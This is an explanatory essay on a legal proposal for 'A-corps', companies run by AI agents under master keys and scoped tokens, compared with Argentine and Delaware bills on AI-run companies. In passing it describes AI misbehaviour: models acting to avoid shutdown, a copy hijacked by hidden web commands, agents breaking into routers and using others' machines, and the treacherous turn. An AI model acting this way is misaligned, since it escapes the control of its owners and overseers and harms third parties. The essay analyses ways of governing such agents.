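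That goes too far, because an owner who can't control an agent can still decide whether to use it. Suppose the purchasing agent saves the furniture maker €30,000 a year and costs its suppliers an average of €40,000, whatever precautions anyone takes. If the furniture maker has to pay for the harm, it will stop using the agent. Otherwise it will keep the agent, leaving the firm and its suppliers together €10,000 a year worse off. The case for penalising agents is stronger when the owner can't pay, or when an agent is worth using but would do less harm if it were penalised for carelessness.

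### Anna and Betty

A penalty has to reach the entity that has the goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. The law therefore has to tell the twins apart and punish the one who misbehaved.

Now suppose that both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to whatever Betty does, and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. In that case, the law has to punish both twins for what either one does. Arbel and colleagues mention a real case in Brazil where a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins had fathered a child, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

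If all 18 instances of the purchasing agent pursue one goal, and it doesn't matter which of them achieves it, shutting down copy 11 is like punishing Anna. But if copy 11 has a goal of its own, penalizing the other 17 instances may not affect it. Rewards can also fail if they target the wrong unit. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise will work only if the right unit is the weights, rather than an instance or a swarm.

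Arbel and colleagues say agents have goals only in the sense that they behave as if they were pursuing them, and change course when one route becomes harder. A fine can therefore influence an agent by making its goal harder to reach, even if the agent feels no fear. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that talk of goals mistakes software for a person, but a court would still have no way of finding out which goals copy 11 was pursuing or which other copies shared them. Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp so that courts would not need this information.

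### One company for all the copies

An A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its human owners would have to register their names, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the register showed the new owner. The owners would give an AI manager a *master key*, a secret key that lets its holder do anything the company may do. The manager could then issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents, much as the coordinator obtains a token for each copy in an ordinary login system.

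Arbel and colleagues apply this to their story about the home assistant and its 17 copies. To speed up the internet connection, the copies consult another developer's model and send out small open-weight agents to examine nearby routers. The small agents use a mapping service called MeshBoost. By the time the FBI arrives, the small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of the assistant recorded in the log.

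With an A-corp, the assistant would hold the master key of "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291". The A-corp's tokens would let copy 1 view the network settings but not change them, copy 5 research optimisation services but not pay for them, and copy 12 spend up to $100. The outside model could only read the settings. Anyone dealing with these agents would check their tokens and would not need to know whether copies 1 and 5 were the same agent.

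The law would treat every act under the company's credential as the company's own. This is stricter than the rule for employers. Walmart's liability for an employee's act can depend on what the employee's job was, but an A-corp couldn't argue that a subagent had exceeded its role, because the subagent would have no separate legal existence. If the purchasing agent had been an A-corp, the laptop dealer could have claimed €48,000 from it without finding out which copy placed the order or why.

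Under the same rule, an act done without the credential doesn't legally count as the A-corp's. This is a problem in the home-network case, because the agents got into other people's networks with default passwords, which required no token. If the assistant had paid MeshBoost, the signature on the payment could have led investigators to the A-corp and its owner. But the break-in would have carried no signature, and the limits on the tokens wouldn't have prevented it.

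### Will lasting agents emerge?

A company whose agents have conflicting goals would be no easier to deter than one twin who doesn't care about the other. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop stable, shared goals without anyone imposing them. Their argument starts from their *resource constraint thesis*, which holds that an agent needs money to buy things and computing power to run, whatever its goal. If agents can hold these only through A-corps, the agents that run an A-corp have a reason to protect what it owns.

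The holder of the master key would therefore choose its helpers carefully. An agent with different goals could spend the company's money on those goals, or commit a crime for which the company would pay. Suppose one copy of an assistant holds the master key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy might let the Copenhagen copy look up airport taxis, and widen its powers if it proved reliable. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps may end up organised like ordinary firms, with a few founders who share a goal and many employees with limited powers.

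Arbel and colleagues expect selection to eliminate A-corps whose managers choose badly. If two agents with opposing goals have full access to one bank account, each will try to spend the money before the other does, and the company soon won't be able to pay for the computing power its agents run on. The A-corps that survive should be those whose agents work towards the same goals, and a court could fine such a company and expect it to take more care afterwards.

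Little of this has direct experimental support.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Agents make choices that their owners didn't foresee | Experiments by others, including the share-trading study |
| Agents change their behaviour when legal penalties change | An online simulation, with no results in the paper |
| Agents need money and computing power | General reasoning about any goal |
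| Key holders share control only with agents that have similar goals | Comparison with founders and their staff |
| Badly organised A-corps run out of money | Comparison with competition between firms |

Arbel and colleagues built the simulation to show how real language models respond to changing legal incentives, and they invite sceptical readers to try it. They describe it in a single paragraph and don't report which models they tested or what happened. Even if the results were good, a model that picks the lawful option when a prompt mentions a fine may behave differently when the fine is uncertain and months away.

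The argument works best for agents with long-term plans. Copy 11 ended at noon, so a fine six months later would take nothing it could still use. A manager that expected to run the company for years would have a reason to supervise its copies more closely. But if the coordinator's only goal was to finish that morning's shopping list, the fine would also come too late to affect that goal.

The owners complicate the argument further, because they can take the company's money out as dividends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner won't naturally want agents to spend the company's money on the agents' own goals. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might still allow some of this spending, as a kind of salary. If owners don't allow it, the agents have less reason to protect the company's assets.

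Agents can also use resources they don't own. Arbel and colleagues argue that a copy that escaped with its weights would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would rather deal with an A-corp they can sue. That might stop a copy that has to pay, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's machines without renting them.

A shared goal does not guarantee good behaviour either, since the teams in the sepsis experiments often did worse than a single instance of the same model. An A-corp that hides the harm it does could also outlast an honest competitor, because selection favours whatever keeps a company in business.

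### Stolen keys and copies that disagree

Taken literally, the rule that every signed act belongs to the company would also cover acts signed by a thief who steals the master key. The thief could empty the A-corp's accounts and sign contracts that the company would have to honour. This protects the laptop dealer, who can't tell the thief from the real manager, and it gives the company a strong reason to guard its key. But the owner could lose the whole investment without doing anything wrong.

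Arbel and colleagues describe how a firm can revoke an employee's token after someone steals a laptop, but they don't explain how to replace a stolen master key. The owner could perhaps ask the registry to list a new public key. Dealers who checked the registry would then reject the thief and every token that depended on the old key, so all 17 copies would need new tokens to resume work. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a later CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same three authors, describes a key issued by the government, which could presumably withdraw it too.

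An operator can also copy the master key accidentally by starting new instances from a snapshot that contains it. All 18 instances could then bind the company to anything. Arbel and colleagues think this would matter little if any copy's success counts as success for all of them, but a great deal if each copy has the goal of doing the job *itself*, because the copies would then compete for the company's money. They expect a competitive agent to keep its key from its copies, which requires the agent to know its own goals. They cite experiments in which models could report some of their internal states, but concede that agents may understand their own goals no better than humans understand theirs.

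Goals can also diverge after the split. Copy 11 may have shared the coordinator's goals at 10:00, read a web page with hidden commands at 10:35, and been following a stranger's instructions by 10:40. A token with a low spending limit would have contained the damage even though the coordinator had no reason to distrust copy 11. An operator can issue such tokens today without forming an A-corp.

### How much money does an A-corp need?

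*Limited liability* means that a company's owners can lose what they invested but don't have to pay any debts beyond that. Arbel and colleagues would keep it for A-corps, partly to encourage people to use them. This is a problem when an A-corp has little money, because it then has little to lose.

Suppose an A-corp can take a gamble that does harm *H* with probability *p* and otherwise earns *g*. If the company owns assets worth *A*, and *A* is less than *H*, the most it can lose is *A*. A manager that considers only the company's average result will take the gamble whenever

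(1 − *p*)*g* > *pA*

even if the average harm, *pH*, is much larger than the average gain. Say the gamble earns €20,000 nine times in ten and does €500,000 of harm the other time. The average gain is €18,000 and the average harm is €50,000, so nobody should take it. But a company with €10,000 loses only €1,000 on average, so the gamble looks very profitable. It stops being profitable only when the company owns more than €180,000.

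Deterring rarer disasters requires even more money. If the chance of harm is one in a hundred and the harm is €5 million, the average harm is still €50,000, but the company would need nearly €2 million before the gamble stopped looking worthwhile. Underfunding therefore leaves victims uncompensated and removes most of the deterrent on the agents, which was the reason for creating the A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability still leaves owners exposed in many cases. Courts can *pierce the veil*, making owners pay personally, when a company has too little money or when its owners mix its funds with their own or use it to hide fraud. Limited liability also doesn't protect someone who orders a crime or negligently builds a harmful AI system. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

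An owner could also divide one A-corp into many. If a company with €180,000 becomes 18 companies with €10,000 each, one for every instance, each instance again has a reason to take the gamble. Arbel and colleagues answer in a footnote that registering and funding every company costs money and hinders business, and that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries. This is a good reason not to expect one owner to have millions of A-corps, but an owner could set up 18 without much difficulty.

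Existing law may not prevent this kind of splitting. One veil-piercing case they cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), concerned a New York taxi business that operated through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that a company's having too little money to pay a victim was not enough by itself to make its owner personally liable. With a public record of owners, a court could at least see that the 18 companies belonged to the same person. Requiring each company to hold a high minimum amount of capital would make splitting more expensive.

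### Making registration compulsory

The proposal depends on a public registry that lists each A-corp's owners and public keys, and perhaps the limits on what each agent may do. The state or another trusted authority would vouch for the keys, much as certificate authorities do for websites. Arbel and colleagues see no need for a blockchain, since the aim is to help governments trace agents to known humans.

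Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to insist on dealing with A-corps, because nobody can sue an unregistered agent. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check a credential beforehand. Some agents will lie about whom they represent, and some customers, such as money launderers, prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and to require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm. A milder version would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care.

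Such a law could punish an unregistered agent's operator only after someone had identified them. Arbel and colleagues say they will address single catastrophic harms and criminals who switch identities, but their section on objections discusses neither. It does discuss the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. They argue that A-corps would reduce this danger by offering agents a lawful way to acquire resources that courts can see and seize. Other A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop a rogue one. But an A-corp could also help a dangerous agent gain power, and a court that has seen only good behaviour would have no reason to seize its resources.

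Another objection is that successful A-corps could leave AI systems in control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments can tax A-corps and share the money. They assume humans will keep the power to vote and regulate, which is less certain if A-corps become rich enough to influence politics.

### Keeping responsibility with people and firms

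Other legal scholars would keep responsibility with humans. Arbel and colleagues cite Jack Balkin, who sees the main legal question as which people should have which rights and duties when an AI system does good or harm. They report that Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that existing technical and commercial systems already prevent much of the bad behaviour people fear from agents. Desai and Riedl would leave responsibility with humans and the firms that deploy the agents.

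This approach suits the laptop case well. The software firm can set spending limits, test its agent and buy insurance, and it will probably still exist next year. If the firm had to pay for all the harm its agents did, whether or not it was careless, it would have a much stronger reason to prevent the €500,000 gamble than an A-corp with only €10,000 to lose.

Firm liability is weakest when the firm is bankrupt or impossible to find. An A-corp helps with bankruptcy only if someone has put enough money into it beforehand, and compulsory insurance could do the same without a new kind of company. An A-corp helps with tracing only if the agent registers, and a simple registry of responsible persons has the same limitation. The A-corp's advantage over these alternatives would be its effect on the agents' own behaviour, which is the part of the proposal with the least evidence.

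Arbel and colleagues report that Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), favours a ban on companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime and might move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries can require registration before a company may sell to their residents or buy computing power. That could work against a business that needs American customers, but it would be less effective against one that can operate on a few stolen machines.

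### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would allow companies run entirely by AI agents. The bill would also replace the 1972 companies law and recognise DAOs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, Article 14 would require an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its AI agents cause.

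Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approve of making the company pay, but object that the bill includes no registries or keys and doesn't require disclosure of who ultimately owns the company. A victim who can't tell which company's agent did the damage has nobody to claim compensation from. They think the same gap underlies the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that legal personhood would give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems, and that named owners and revocable credentials would address his concern.

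At a Senate committee hearing in June, the bill drew objections about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. The committee resumed its debate in August (Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*). At the end of that month, the bill's supporters were negotiating changes to win enough votes (Beraza (2026), in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*).

### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a type of company called an *artificial intelligence company* (AIC) and test it in a supervised 30-month programme. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature wouldn't consider the proposal until 2027.

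Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its *member*. Under the general rules, the member could be an individual or a Delaware company, but only a Delaware company or similar entity could apply to join the trial. An AIC couldn't own another AIC. The public certificate would name the member but not the people behind it, so a victim's search could end at a shell company. The committee running the trial would know more, because applicants would have to supply contact details and disclose the legal history of their key staff. A company would also need a separate application for each use it wanted to test, so it couldn't set up 18 AICs without the committee knowing.

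The AIC alone would owe its debts, provided that it was "adequately capitalized". Among other things, it would need enough money for its business and a minimum amount of cash set by Delaware's Secretary of State. The member would still be liable for using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or for allowing business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. A violation would count as wilful if the member knew or should have known that the law prohibited such conduct.

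The member would also have to add money whenever the AIC fell below the capital requirement, and a creditor could enforce that duty. Taken literally, the duty could undo much of the member's protection. If a €48,000 judgment left the AIC short of money, the dealer might be able to make the member cover the shortfall. Jenkins (2026) reports that another commentator, Ann Lipton, questions whether the entity would protect its owners as intended. Jenkins objects to the aim, asking why anyone would want to shield "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

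Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the case for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, arguing that a ban would fail and that AI-run businesses would move offshore. Both have a stake in the plan. John Nay heads Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the rules. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State, who would chair the committee that admits companies, and she has said that fees from a new kind of company would benefit the state. Delaware already gets about a third of its revenue from companies registered there. This sort of competition for registrations could prove LoPucki right, although the trial would involve far more supervision than an ordinary company faces.

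A useful feature of the algorithmic corporation is that victims wouldn't have to prove what an AI agent knew or meant. A court would presume that the agent knew any fact it held or could derive from its training, and that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. The company or its member could try to prove otherwise.

The draft's definitions would let AICs in the trial deal only with companies and other organisations, not with individual customers. AICs would have to disclose in advance who their member was and when the test would end. These disclosures would warn business partners but would not help a stranger whom an AIC injures. When Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's main drafter whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", then added that he didn't think a company would do that.

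The Secretary of State could suspend a company's participation immediately and order its AIC dissolved. Every applicant would have to swear that it could shut down its agent. But the draft has no rules on copies or subagents, so it is unclear whether the purchasing agent's 18 instances would count as one agent. Dissolving the AIC wouldn't stop the instances, so the member would have to find and stop each one, including any that had moved to a machine the member didn't control.
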